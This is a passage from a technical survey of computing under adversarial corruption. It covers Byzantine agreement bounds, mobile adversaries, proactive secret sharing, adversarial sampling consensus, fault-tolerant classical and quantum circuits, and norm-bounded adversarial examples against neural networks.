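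If messages carry no signatures, a solution exists for n generals, f of them traitors, exactly when n ≥ 3f + 1, so three generals cannot cope with one traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives the order to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat. Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders. He has to obey a loyal commander, so he must attack in both cases. By the same reasoning, a lieutenant who is ordered to retreat must retreat, whatever the other one reports. A treacherous commander can therefore make the two loyal lieutenants disagree by ordering one to attack and the other to retreat.

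Lamport and colleagues advise readers to be "very suspicious of such nonrigorous reasoning", because they had seen equally plausible proofs of false results. Intuition had already misled people on this question. In his comment on *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980), Lamport writes that people had generally assumed three processors could tolerate one faulty one.

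*Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) outlines a proof that three members cannot guarantee agreement when one is corrupted, in a version of the problem where every member starts with a bit. The honest members must agree on a bit, and if they all start with the same one, they must choose it. Suppose programs A, B and C achieve this with one corrupted member. Connect two copies of each in a ring, in the order A₀, B₀, C₀, A₁, B₁, C₁, and give each copy the bit in its subscript. Any two neighbours in the ring receive the same messages as they would in a network of three whose third member is corrupt and imitates the other four copies. B₀ and C₀ must therefore choose 0, and A₁ and B₁ must choose 1. But C₀ and A₁ are also neighbours, so they must agree, which is a contradiction.

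The result for three members extends to larger networks. If 3f generals could cope with f traitors, three generals could cope with one traitor by each simulating f of the 3f generals.

Four generals can tolerate one traitor. The commander sends his order, the three lieutenants tell each other what they received, and each takes the majority. If one lieutenant lies, the other two each still have two correct reports out of three. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and end up with the same three reports, so they reach the same decision. For more traitors, Lamport and colleagues repeat this exchange recursively, and the number of messages grows quickly. With ten generals and three traitors, a single order takes 3,609 messages.

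Signatures prevent a lieutenant from misreporting the commander's order, so a solution exists for any number of traitors. If each member starts with a value and the loyal members have to outvote the traitors, n must still be at least 2f + 1. In either case, every member ends up with its own copy of the decision. Anyone who needs a single answer still has to combine the copies, as with majority voting inside one machine.

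### Faults that move

These results assume that the same members stay corrupt throughout. *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) introduced the mobile adversary, which chooses which members to corrupt at the start of every round. It can corrupt only a fixed fraction of the network at a time, but it can eventually reach every member. It has unlimited computing power, can read and change everything in the corrupted members' working memory, and can control what they send.

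When the adversary leaves a member, that member reboots. It loads a clean copy of its program from read-only memory, erases its working memory and receives new random bits. The adversary cannot change the program, just as it cannot change the rule of a cellular automaton. The member needs new random bits because an adversary that had read the old ones could use them to predict everything the member did next.

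Ostrovsky and Yung proved that a network can tolerate the corruption of some constant fraction of its members, although they did not calculate that fraction. Below it, the network can keep data correct and secret and carry out any computation, with only a polynomial increase in the work. To do this, the members jointly store each member's state and keep changing the stored form. A rebooted member gets its current state back from the others. The paper is an extended abstract that only outlines the proofs.

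The members can't pause, even for a constant number of rounds, because that would let the adversary break the system's security. They must also be able to erase data, since the adversary could otherwise collect old information from one member after another.

### How moving faults change the bounds

When a fault leaves a member, the member's data may still be wrong. Bonomi, Del Pozzo and colleagues (2016), in *Approximate Agreement under Mobile Byzantine Faults*, call such a member "cured" and show that its behaviour determines how many members the network needs. In their problem, each member starts with a number, such as a temperature reading. The honest members must bring their numbers within a chosen distance of each other, without leaving the range of their starting numbers.

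They use an earlier result that assigns each kind of fault a cost. A member that sends different values to different members costs three, one that sends the same wrong value to everyone costs two, and one whose failure is obvious to everyone costs one. The number of members n must exceed the total cost. With f moving faults, each round has up to f corrupted members and up to f cured ones:

| Cured members | Condition | Faults tolerated among 1,000 members |
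|---|---|---|
| Never send wrong messages, because faults move only along with messages | n > 3f | 333 |
| Know their state and stay silent for a round | n > 4f | 249 |
| Don't know, and send one possibly wrong value to everyone | n > 5f | 199 |
| Don't know, and send messages that the adversary prepared | n > 6f | 166 |

Suppose there are five members and one moving fault, and cured members stay silent. The three healthy members hold 20, 21 and 22 degrees. Each honest member receives their numbers and one from the corrupted member, discards the highest and the lowest, and averages the other two. If the false number is 0, the result is 20.5, and if it is 100, the result is 21.5. The spread falls from two degrees to at most one, and the cured member has a good value again before the adversary moves on.

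With four members, only two healthy values remain, say 20 and 22. A member that receives 0 as the false number keeps 20, and one that receives 100 keeps 22, so their values get no closer. Bonomi and colleagues proved that no other method can do better than the bounds in the table.

For exact agreement, they report the same four bounds from earlier work. Later researchers lowered the bound for silent cured members from n > 6f to n > 4f. The bounds also depend on the details of the model. *Agreement Protocols on an Arbitrary Network* (2017) gives a protocol for n > 6f in its own model and proves that n ≤ 5f is impossible, which leaves 5f < n ≤ 6f unresolved. *Reliable Broadcast despite Mobile Byzantine Faults* (2023) proves that, in one model of moving faults, members can reliably pass on a message exactly when n > 5f.

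### Proactive secret sharing

A moving adversary threatens secrets even if it changes nothing, because it can remember what it has read. Secret sharing protects a secret by dividing it among several servers. Suppose the secret is 5 and all arithmetic is modulo 11, so only the remainder after division by 11 counts. Whoever sets up the system picks a random line that equals 5 at x = 0, such as 5 + 3x, and gives servers 1, 2 and 3 its values at x = 1, 2 and 3. These shares are 8, 0 and 3.

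Any two shares determine the line and therefore the secret. If servers 1 and 2 hold the shares s₁ and s₂, the secret is 2s₁ − s₂, which here is 16 − 0 = 16, or 5 modulo 11. A single share reveals nothing about the secret, because each of the 11 possible secrets lies on exactly one line through that share. If a polynomial of degree k replaces the line, finding the secret takes k + 1 shares.

An adversary that reads server 1 in January and server 2 in June still learns the secret. Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues (1995), in *Proactive secret sharing*, prevent this by changing the shares regularly without changing the secret. In each period, the servers add a random line that is zero at x = 0, such as 4x:

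| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old shares, from 5 + 3x | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Added values, from 4x | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| New shares, from 5 + 7x | 1 | 8 | 4 |

The new shares of servers 1 and 2 give 2 − 8 = −6, which is again 5 modulo 11. But combining server 1's old share with server 2's new share gives 16 − 8 = 8, which is wrong. If the added line is zx, this combination gives 5 − 2z. Because z is random, the result is equally likely to be any of the 11 numbers and reveals nothing about the secret.

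Each server picks a random line and sends each of the others their value on it. Every server then adds up the values it receives, so the added line is the sum of all these lines and no single server chooses it. For example, the lines x, 5x and 9x add up to 15x, which is 4x modulo 11.

The servers can also restore a lost share without revealing the secret. Suppose server 3 has lost its new share, 4. Servers 1 and 2 choose a random line that is zero at x = 3, such as 2x + 5, and add its values at x = 1 and x = 2 to their respective shares, which changes 1 and 8 into 8 and 6. Server 3 draws the line through these two values and finds its share, 4, at x = 3. At x = 0 it finds 10, from which it learns nothing about the secret, 5.

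The guarantee depends on several further assumptions:

- The adversary corrupts at most k servers in any period, and k is less than n/2. A server that it corrupts during a refresh counts in both periods. In the example, an adversary inside server 1 at that time would see both 8 and 1, and could combine them with an old or a new share from another server.
- Honest servers erase their old shares. If server 2 kept its old 0, an adversary that had earlier read the 8 from server 1 could break in later and work out the secret.
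- Corrupted servers can be cleaned. Someone has to reboot them with correct programs, and the other servers have to restore their shares. Otherwise the adversary could gradually destroy the secret.
- The system starts out correctly, and the servers have sources of randomness, a common clock and a broadcast channel that reaches everyone.
- The adversary can't break the encryption and signatures. The servers also have to replace their private keys in every period, because a moving adversary could otherwise collect them all.

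A corrupted server could sabotage a refresh by contributing a line such as 1 + 2x, which would change the secret from 5 to 6. To prevent this, each server publishes data that lets the others check its line without learning it. Nikov, Nikova and Preneel (2007), in *On Proactive Verifiable Secret Sharing Schemes*, describe a scheme in which an adversary that had read a server's old share could use this published data to update the part of the share it needed. In the example above, this would be like announcing the line 4x, so that anyone who knew the old 8 could add 4 and get the new 1. Nikov and colleagues note that the schemes of this kind they attack remain secure if the adversary cannot move between servers.

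Researchers have since relaxed some of these assumptions. *APSS*, by Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse, removed the need for synchronised servers, which matters because an attacker can slow machines or delay messages. *Leakage-Resilient Computation via Matrix Refreshing* (2026) studies two parties who both leak information during every refresh. For each party, the adversary chooses a function of everything that party holds, including its old and new shares, and sees the result. The results must be limited in some way, or the adversary could read both shares in full.

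The basic method is still in use. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) uses it to protect keys for signatures designed to resist quantum computers. *Pivot* (2026) uses it to protect a master key, and the servers keep using their old shares until the new ones are ready so that nobody mixes the two.

### Agreement by repeated sampling

The exchange of orders among generals takes too many messages for a network with a million members. Members send fewer messages if each one asks a few random others for their values in every round and then updates its own. *Stabilizing Consensus with the Power of Two Choices* (Doerr, Goldberg and colleagues, 2010) allows an adversary to change the values of up to T members at any time. *Simple Dynamics for Plurality Consensus* (2013) defines such an adversary more exactly, as one that knows every member's state at the end of each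 round and makes its changes just before the next.

Under the median rule, each member takes the median of its own value and those of two random members. Under the three-sample majority rule, each member takes the majority of three values and uses some tie-breaking method if all three differ. When there are only two possible values, the median of three values is also their majority.

Doerr and colleagues proved that, for T up to √n, the median rule brings nearly everyone to the same value within a constant multiple of log n · log log n rounds. Agreement can never be complete because the adversary can change T members again after every round, so they only require all but some multiple of T members to agree. Members never find out that they have reached agreement, so they have to keep sampling.

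The limit of about √n comes from the difficulty of breaking a tie. Suppose a million members are split almost evenly between two values, and let the lead be the size of the larger group minus half a million. A round of sampling multiplies a small lead by 1.5 on average, but chance also changes it by about 430 members, or 0.43√n, in a typical round.

An adversary that can change 100 members per round can reduce the lead by 100 before each round. A lead of more than 300 still grows on average, because 1.5 × (300 − 100) = 300. From an exact tie, chance alone produces a lead this large in about half of all rounds, so one value soon wins. An adversary that can change 5,000 members can cancel any lead that chance is likely to produce and keep the network divided. *Breaking the Ω̃(√n) Barrier* (2018) states that the median rule fails once the adversary can cause on the order of √(n log n) faults,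 which is a few thousand for a million members.

*Tight Analysis for the 3-Majority Consensus Dynamics* (Ghaffari and Lengler, 2017) proves that the majority rule with n members and k competing values takes on the order of k log n rounds, which is the best possible for this rule. This holds if the adversary changes at most a small constant times √n/k^1.5 members per round. For a million members and ten values, √n/k^1.5 is about 32. As in the example above, the proof requires the adversary's effect to be weaker than the random changes.

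Maintaining an agreement is much easier than reaching one. Each round of sampling changes a fraction q of wrong members to about 3q² − 2q³, by the earlier formula for a vote of three. An adversary that changes 9% of members before every round can therefore raise the fraction of wrong members to at most about 15%, which the next round of sampling reduces to about 6%. By the same calculation, a large network can maintain its agreement if the adversary changes up to 9.6% of members per round.

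A million members that each sample three others could thus preserve a bit for an extremely long time, even if an adversary changes 90,000 members of its choice every round. Toom's rule, in which each cell also reads three values, withstands only one such change per round. The network tolerates more because its members choose new random partners every round, and the adversary must act before it knows who those partners are.

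With more than two values, the median rule may lead the network to settle on a value that nobody held at the start, a weakness that the majority rule avoids. Becchetti, Clementi and colleagues (2015), in *Stabilizing Consensus with Many Opinions*, consider a network in which half the members hold 1 and half hold 3, and an adversary changes a few of them to 2. A member that sees one of each value takes the median, which is 2. As long as 1 and 3 stay balanced, the number of 2s grows by about half each round, so the network may settle on 2. Under the majority rule, the number of 2s falls by about half each round.

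Recent work has made more progress on sampling without an adversary than with one. *3-Majority and 2-Choices with Many Opinions* (2025) gives nearly exact times for any number of values, but leaves the case with an adversary to future research. *Limit Laws for Consensus Protocols on the Complete Graph* (2026) still cites Ghaffari and Lengler for the results with an adversary.

Networks can tolerate larger attacks if the goal or the adversary is weaker. *Adversarially-Robust Gossip Algorithms for Approximate Quantile and Mean Computations* (2025) lets the adversary alter the messages of a constant fraction of members in each round, but requires only an approximate median. The adversary again does not know in advance which partners the members will choose.

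*A Lightweight Approach for State Machine Replication* (2025) uses a version of the median rule to keep copies of a service consistent across many servers. The method tolerates an adversary that blocks a tenth of the servers in each round, and agreement takes on the order of log n rounds. But this adversary can only block servers, not change their values, and its information about the network is always one round old.

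## Circuits that survive chosen corruption of many bits at every step

In proactive secret sharing, each server holds one point of a line, and any two points determine the line. Points on lines and curves can also encode an entire computation. In 2026, Anshu and colleagues used this encoding to rebuild any circuit so that it still works when an adversary corrupts almost a constant fraction of its bits at every step.

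Ostrovsky and Yung's networks also withstand a moving adversary that controls a constant fraction of the members, but those members are whole computers. In a circuit the parts are single bits, and each gate reads only two or three of them. The adversary may corrupt any of these bits, including those used to correct errors. As in other circuit models, it cannot change the wiring or the choice of gates.

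### Why the input has to arrive encoded

Suppose a circuit must decide whether the number of 1s in its input is even. If the adversary flips one input bit before any gate reads it, the circuit receives a valid input with the opposite answer. No later step can detect the change, because the run is now identical to an uncorrupted run on the other input. As noted earlier, a one-bit output has the same weakness. Both the input and the output must therefore be codewords of an error-correcting code.

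The definition uses three thresholds. Let R̄ be the logical circuit, R the physical circuit that replaces it, and Enc_in and Enc_out the encodings of inputs and outputs. R is fault-tolerant with thresholds λ_in, λ_run and λ_out if the following holds for every input x:

If R starts from a word that differs from Enc_in(x) in fewer than λ_in places, and the adversary corrupts fewer than λ_run places after each step, then R ends with a word that differs from Enc_out(R̄(x)) in fewer than λ_out places.

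With thresholds of 100, 10 and 50, for example, the input may contain up to 99 errors and the adversary may add up to nine more after every step, but the output must contain at most 49. Because λ_out is no larger than λ_in, the output can serve as the input of another such circuit, and any number of circuits can be chained this way.

The encoding must not depend on the function being computed. Romashchenko points out that the problem would otherwise be trivial. Whoever encoded the input could include the answer, and the circuit would only have to preserve it.

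In the theorem, the code depends only on the number of logical bits. For a circuit with N physical bits, all three thresholds are at least

N / 2^(c(log N)^(2/3)),

where c is a constant. The number of bits and the number of steps each grow by at most a factor of the same form. This factor grows more slowly than any fixed power of N, so for large enough N the circuit withstands more than N^0.99 chosen errors per step, and eventually more than N^0.999. The tolerated fraction does shrink to zero as N grows, which is why the theorem falls just short of a constant fraction.

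### Computing with values of polynomials

The scheme stores data in Reed–Solomon codes, whose codewords list the values of a polynomial at fixed points. A small example uses the points 0, 1, 2 and 3, with all arithmetic modulo 7. To store two numbers, the encoder finds the line that has these values at 0 and 1, and records its values at all four points. The numbers 1 and 3 give the line 1 + 2x and the codeword 1, 3, 5, 0. The numbers 3 and 4 give the line 3 + x and the codeword 3, 4, 5, 6.

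Two different lines agree in at most one point, so any two codewords differ in at least three of the four places. A decoder can therefore correct one wrong value.

Adding the two codewords place by place gives 4, 0, 3, 6. These are the values of 4 + 3x, the sum of the lines, so the result is the codeword for the sums of the stored numbers. Each addition uses only one place of each codeword, so a wrong value in the third place can spoil only the third place of the result.

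Multiplication also works place by place, but it changes the code:

| | At 0 | At 1 | At 2 | At 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2x | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 + x | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Product, 3 + 2x² | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Line through the first two products, 3 + 2x | 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 |

The first two places of the product hold the right answers, since 1 × 3 = 3 and 3 × 4 = 12, which is 5 modulo 7. But the four values now lie on a parabola. Two parabolas can agree at two points, so the minimum distance between codewords has fallen from 3 to 2. A decoder can still detect a single error but cannot always locate it. Another multiplication would give a polynomial of degree 4. Any four values fit a polynomial of degree 3, so the code would have no redundancy left.

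Longer codes can tolerate more errors. If a codeword has 100 places and stores 25 numbers, its minimum distance is 76. One multiplication reduces this to 52, which still lets a decoder correct 25 errors. Repeated multiplications would use up this distance too, so the circuit has to lower the degree after each one.

In the last row of the table, the circuit keeps the two products, 3 and 5, and encodes them again as a line. This restores the distance of 3, but it can spread an error in either product. If the adversary had changed the 5 to a 6, the new line would be 3 + 3x, with the values 3, 6, 2, 5. One error would have become three, and the result would be a valid codeword for the wrong numbers.

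### Arrays with many directions

To make this step safe, Anshu and colleagues arrange the data in an array in which every row and every column is a codeword. The two codewords above extend to this one:

```
1 3 5 0
3 4 5 6
5 5 5 5
0 6 5 4
```

The top left corner holds the four logical numbers, which determine the other twelve values. Any two different arrays of this kind differ in at least 3 × 3 = 9 places.

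Running the decoder on every row and then on every column corrects any three errors in this array. At most one row can contain two or more of the three errors, so the first pass leaves at most one row wrong. Every column then has at most one wrong value, which the second pass corrects. Four errors at the corners of a rectangle can defeat this procedure, because two rows then contain two errors each.

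The array also limits the damage when the circuit lowers the degree. The circuit re-encodes each row separately, so one wrong value can ruin only its own row. The ruined row adds only one error to each column, which column decoders can correct if the columns are long enough. The circuit corrects errors, lowers the degree in one direction, corrects errors again, and then moves to the next direction.

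The actual arrays have u directions and n cells in every line, so N = nᵘ, not counting working space. If a line's decoder works whenever the line has fewer than λ errors, one pass in each direction removes any set of fewer than λᵘ errors, provided no new ones occur.

So far, a gate can only combine numbers at the same position in two arrays. To combine two numbers in the same array, the circuit removes the encoding in one direction. In the example, removing the column encoding leaves the top two rows, each still a codeword that stores two numbers. The circuit can add or multiply these rows place by place and then encode the columns again. With u directions, removing the encoding in one leaves the data encoded in the other u − 1, so they stay well protected. Numbers that do not share a line have to move first. A sorting network, which is a fixed pattern of exchanges, can rearrange all the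 numbers in a number of steps that is only a power of log N.

### Why errors made during correction stay confined

The adversary also attacks while the decoders are running. One fault in a line's decoder can spoil the whole line, but no cell outside it, because the decoder's gates work only within that line. However, enough spoiled lines can make the decoders of the lines that cross them fail too. Suppose lines have 100 cells and a decoder can fail when 25 are wrong. If the adversary spoils 25 rows of a plane, every column in that plane has 25 wrong cells, so all the column decoders may fail and spoil the whole plane.

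To limit such chain reactions, the proof constructs a set of cells, called the closure, that contains all the damage. The set starts with every line in which a fault occurred. Whenever it contains at least λ/2 cells of some line, the whole line is added, until no more lines qualify.

If a decoder fails although no fault struck its line, the line must have contained at least λ errors. If at least λ/2 of them were in the closure, the whole line is in the closure too. Otherwise, at least λ/2 of them were left over from errors that existed before the correction began. The proof treats those old errors as if decoders failed at λ/2 errors instead of λ. If there were fewer than (λ/2)ᵘ of them at the start, even these weaker decoders remove them all by the end of the last pass. Any errors that remain are therefore in the closure.

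An earlier combinatorial result shows that the closure cannot be much larger than the set it grew from. The ratio is at most

((2ᵘ + 1) · 2n/λ)ᵘ.

For two directions and a decoder that fails at a quarter of the line, this is (5 × 8)² = 1,600. The number is large, but it is the same for a line of 100 cells as for a line of a million.

This bound also explains the exponent 2/3 in the theorem. With more directions the lines are shorter, since n = N^(1/u), so each fault spoils fewer cells and the decoders finish sooner. These two effects contribute a factor that is a fixed power of n. But more directions worsen the bound on the closure, which contains a factor of about 2^(u²). The two factors balance when u² is about (log N)/u, so u is about the cube root of log N. Each factor is then 2 to a power proportional to (log N)^(2/3).

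### How many chosen errors each scheme tolerates

As shown earlier, a repetition scheme with N physical bits for K logical bits cannot withstand N/K chosen errors. With about log K copies of each bit, as in the efficient versions of von Neumann's scheme, this limit is only about log N. Raising the limit to about √N takes as many copies of each bit as there are logical bits.

Codes that store the data jointly can do better with less space. In *Highly Fault-tolerant Parallel Computation*, a short summary of his work, Spielman asks whether a parallel machine needs 2k + 1 copies of every processor to survive the loss of any k. He recalls that Peter Elias called von Neumann's results a "triumph" but thought they had the character of work done before information theory. In the full 1996 paper of the same name, Spielman kept the states of all the processors close to Reed–Solomon codewords throughout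 the computation.

His theorem is about random faults. A computation that takes t steps on w processors can run on faulty ones if the number of processors and the time each increase by only a factor of a power of log w. The chance of failure is at most t · exp(−w^(1/4)), which for 100 million processors is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ per step of the original computation. To be this reliable, repetition alone would need a number of copies that grows as a power of w.

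The same scheme is much weaker against chosen errors. Mikhailin (2018) states in lecture slides on the scheme, *Highly Fault-Tolerant Parallel Computation*, that with w processors the decoder corrects a fraction w^(−3/4) of errors, or one in a million for 100 million processors. Anshu and colleagues put the limit at about N^(1/4) chosen errors, up to logarithmic factors. Spielman's arrays have only two directions, and he corrects errors by a different method.

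Romashchenko showed in 2005 that a circuit can withstand an adversary that corrupts a constant fraction of its bits at every step. But his construction uses 2²ᴷ processors for K logical bits, which is about a million for ten bits and 10⁶⁰ for a hundred.

| Scheme | Physical bits for K logical bits | Chosen errors per step among N bits |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition with about log K copies | About K log K | At most about log N |
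| Repetition with K copies | K² | At most about √N |
| Spielman | K times a power of log K | At most about N^(1/4) |
| Anshu and colleagues | K times 2^(c(log N)^(2/3)) | N / 2^(c(log N)^(2/3)) |
| Romashchenko | 2²ᴷ | A small constant fraction of N |

The table describes how the schemes behave for very large N. The bound that Anshu and colleagues prove for switching between codes divides N by about n⁷ · 2^(u² + 12u) when the decoder corrects a quarter of a line. Even with the best choice of u, N must be around 10²⁰⁰ before this bound allows a single error per step. The scheme may tolerate many more errors than the proof guarantees, as Toom's rule does, but the theorem gives no guarantee for any machine we could build.

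The theorem also does not replace the older ones about random faults, because faults at a constant rate outnumber the corruptions the adversary is allowed once N is large enough. To apply the theorem to such faults, a designer would first have to lower their rate, for instance by simulating each bit with a small circuit that tolerates random faults.

A three-dimensional machine with only short wires can't reach this tolerance either, because an adversary can carry out the sweeping attack described earlier by corrupting about N^(2/3) chosen cells per step. The arrays avoid this limit because they have many more than three dimensions.

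### A constant fraction of faulty gates

In 1995, Anna Gál and Mario Szegedy came close to the goal with a different approach. They arranged the gates of a circuit in levels and let the adversary corrupt a small constant fraction of the gates at every level. Gál's dissertation, *Combinatorial Methods in Boolean Function Complexity*, presents their joint results.

A budget of this form protects small levels completely. If the adversary may corrupt 1% of each level, it cannot corrupt any gate in a level with fewer than 100 gates, so the last few levels, which produce the single output bit, are reliable by assumption. Gál acknowledges this and compares it with building a few critical gates from more expensive hardware.

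Because the adversary may also corrupt inputs, Gál and Szegedy relaxed the task. A circuit computes a function f "loosely" if it outputs 1 whenever f(x) = 1, and outputs 0 whenever f is 0 on x and on every input close to x. For any other input, either output is acceptable. Gál and Szegedy constructed such circuits for every function that depends only on the number of 1s in its input. The number of gates is proportional to the number of input bits, about as few as would be needed without faults.

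No efficient method can do this for every circuit unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The argument starts with a logical formula with 100 variables and adds 9,900 dummy variables. The function f is 1 exactly when the formula is true and all the dummies are 1. Suppose a fault-tolerant circuit for f withstands changes to 1% of its 10,000 inputs and is run with every input set to 1.

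If some assignment makes the formula true, the adversary could have turned that assignment into all 1s by changing at most 100 inputs, so the circuit must output 1. If no assignment does, f is always 0 and the circuit outputs 0. A single run would therefore solve the standard hard problem of determining whether a formula can be true.

Encoding the input avoids this obstacle. Gál and Szegedy proved that for any circuit there is a code and a fault-tolerant circuit of polynomial size that computes the same function from encoded inputs, even when a constant fraction of the gates at every level are faulty. Gál has two reservations about this result. The proof relies on the PCP theorem, a result about checking proofs, so it cannot give a simpler proof of that theorem. The code also depends on the function. The codeword for x includes a proof that f(x) = 1 if that is true and zeros in the same place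 if f(x) = 0, so whoever encodes the input must already have computed f(x).

Gál left open whether a code that does not depend on the function could achieve something similar, and whether there is a proof without the PCP theorem. Anshu and colleagues answer both questions, although their construction tolerates slightly less than a constant fraction of errors.

Researchers have also made the problem easier by restricting what a faulty gate can do. In the short-circuit model, which Gál credits to Kleitman, Leighton and Ma, a corrupted gate has to output one of its own inputs. If a corrupted gate's inputs all agree, its output must match them, so the adversary can't change the result of a vote among copies that are all correct. In this model, circuits can withstand corruption of a constant fraction of the gates on every path from input to output, without encoding the input. These results do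 not apply to an adversary who can set a bit to any value.

### From detecting errors to checking proofs

Anshu and colleagues also constructed circuits that only detect errors. Some of the circuits' bits are detectors, which are all 0 in a run without faults. The final output is guaranteed to be right, up to a few errors, unless at least λ_det detectors were nonzero at some step. This guarantee is much weaker for a machine under constant attack, because the adversary may be able to make that many detectors nonzero in every run.

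In return, the circuit withstands more errors. It only checks whether each line of the array is a codeword, so it does not need decoders. A known theorem guarantees that an array far from every codeword has many lines that fail this check. The thresholds rise to N divided by a power of log N. For K logical bits, the circuit uses at most K^(1+ε) physical bits for any constant ε > 0, but a smaller ε means a higher power of log N.

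Detection is enough to construct probabilistically checkable proofs (PCPs), which are written so that a verifier can catch any false proof with high probability by reading a few randomly chosen places. Suppose someone claims that a circuit accepts at least one input. They could prove this with a record of a run that lists the value of every bit at every step. But a false record might contain only one wrong gate among billions, and random checks would probably miss it.

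The construction prevents this in three stages:

1. It takes a second circuit, which checks such a record. Each gate of the original circuit involves only a few entries, so the second circuit can check all the gates at once in a constant number of steps. It outputs only 0s if the record is correct and ends in acceptance.
2. It converts this checking circuit into one that detects errors.
3. The proof is the complete record of a run of the converted circuit. The verifier picks random places in it and checks that gates acted correctly, that detectors are 0 and that outputs are 0.

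A false proof is then the record of a run with faults. If it contains few wrong gates and sets off few detectors, the guarantee applies, and the output must be close to the encoding of the true result. The true result is not all 0s, because the original circuit accepts no input, so its encoding contains many nonzero values that the output checks detect. Every false proof therefore fails a noticeable fraction of the checks. If that fraction is one in 1,000, the chance that 5,000 random checks all pass is below 1%.

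The basic guarantee assumes a nearly correct input, so the forger could also start the record from a word far from every codeword. The construction closes this gap with extra checks on the first step.

The first stage also keeps the run to only a power of log s steps, where s is the size of the original circuit. The forger can put all the faults into a single step. In a long run, enough faults to overwhelm one step might be a tiny fraction of the whole record, but a short run keeps that fraction from getting very small.

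The verifier reads a number of places that is a power of the logarithm of the proof's length. The best PCPs are shorter and need only a constant number. The new construction is interesting mainly because it does not rely on earlier PCPs, and because a similar approach might work for quantum computers, for which the known proofs of the PCP theorem have been hard to adapt.

### Quantum circuits

A quantum computer stores data in qubits, or more generally in qudits, which have q basic states instead of two. Breuckmann, Golowich and Vazirani (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation with Adversarial Errors*, proved a theorem for quantum circuits similar to the classical one. The best earlier schemes could handle at most about N^(1/3) chosen errors per step, or 1,000 among a billion qudits. The new scheme withstands

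N / 2^(c√(log K))

errors per step, where K is the number of logical qudits. The number of steps grows only by a factor of the form 2^(c√(log K)), but the number of physical qudits can grow to about K⁵, or 10¹⁵ for 1,000 logical qudits.

The adversary knows the whole circuit and can do anything physically possible to the qudits it selects, including correlating their errors. It may also keep a quantum memory, entangled with the computer, from one step to the next.

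The construction again uses arrays of Reed–Solomon codes with many directions, but quantum data can suffer two kinds of error. In the codes that Breuckmann and colleagues use, the measurements that reveal one kind disturb the results for the other, so a measurement can't be checked by repeating it. The scheme instead alternates between the two kinds and relies on the theorem about failing lines, which ensures that a few wrong measurements affect the decoding only slightly. The codes also need qudits with exponentially many basic states. The scheme simulates these with smaller qudits, protects the smaller ones in the same way, and repeats this until the number of basic states, q, is a constant.

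The theorem assumes that classical computation takes no time and makes no errors. The circuit measures some of the qudits and passes the results to a classical computer, which works out the corrections. The adversary can falsify the measurements but not the calculation. Breuckmann and colleagues observe that many theorems in this field make the same assumption, and that even an all-powerful classical computer could not store or process the quantum data by itself. Still, the assumption puts much of the error correction beyond the adversary's reach, which the classical theorem does not do. The paper leaves open whether an efficient decoding algorithm exists.

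### The argument from correlated noise

The first theorems on quantum fault tolerance assumed that errors are random and nearly independent, with any correlation falling off exponentially with distance in space and time. Sceptics, including Leonid Levin and Gil Kalai, questioned this assumption. According to Breuckmann and colleagues, the sceptics argued that physical noise need not be local or independent, and that correlated noise could make fault tolerance impossible in principle. Levin wrote that the environment might be in "devilish states capable of conspiracies which defy imagination".

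The new theorem contradicts the claim that correlation alone is enough to make the computation fail. The computation succeeds as long as the errors stay within the budget at every step, however they are correlated and however long the environment's memory lasts. A sceptic now has to argue that real errors exceed the budget, or that one of the theorem's other assumptions fails.

The fraction of corrupted qudits the construction tolerates shrinks as the machine grows, so noise that affects a fixed 0.1% of them at every step eventually exceeds that fraction. The older theorems cover such noise if it is nearly independent, and the new one covers arbitrarily correlated noise if it affects few enough qudits. Neither covers noise that affects a constant fraction of a very large machine in the worst possible pattern.

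The budget also counts how many qudits the noise touches, regardless of how strongly it affects them. A stray field that turns every qudit by a tiny angle touches all N at once, so the theorem as stated does not apply to it. Whether the older theorems apply depends on whether such disturbances are weak and independent enough in actual devices.

The last difficulty is geometric. Breuckmann and colleagues note that their scheme could probably run with connections only between neighbours if space had as many dimensions as the array has directions, but that number has to grow with the machine. They leave open how many chosen errors a quantum computer can withstand in a fixed number of dimensions.

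## Neural networks under bounded attack

Toom and Gács wrote the rules of their automata, so they could choose rules they could prove something about. A neural network is a formula with up to billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them on examples until most of the network's answers are right. The usual adversary against a neural network also differs, because it changes only the input, once, before the computation starts.

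This adversary is far weaker than one that strikes any part of a machine at every step, but it can defeat most networks. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) credit two groups with the discovery. Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade trained classifiers by solving an optimisation problem. Szegedy and colleagues found that image classifiers make mistakes on pictures that look the same as ones they classify correctly, and named such inputs adversarial examples.

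### A budget measured by a norm

An image is a list of numbers x, such as the brightness of each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The adversary may replace x with any x′ for which

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The norm ‖·‖ measures the size of the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common choice for small photographs is an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which lets the adversary shift every pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) illustrates an ℓ2 budget of 1, which could turn one pixel from black to white or change 100 pixels by 25 levels each. The ℓ0 norm counts the numbers that have changed, as the budgets in earlier sections did.

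A classifier f is ε-robust at x if f(x′) = f(x) for every allowed x′. Its robust accuracy is the probability that it is both correct and ε-robust at a randomly drawn input. The adversary normally knows the weights and the defence, but not the random numbers the defence will draw.

This model leaves out many attacks. Rotating a photograph slightly, or putting a sticker on the object in it, changes many pixels by more than ε without confusing a person. An adversary might also tamper with the training examples, the weights or the hardware. In the terms used for automata and circuits, the model assumes that all the damage is in the input and the machine itself has no faults, so even perfect robustness would not protect a network whose own parts fail.

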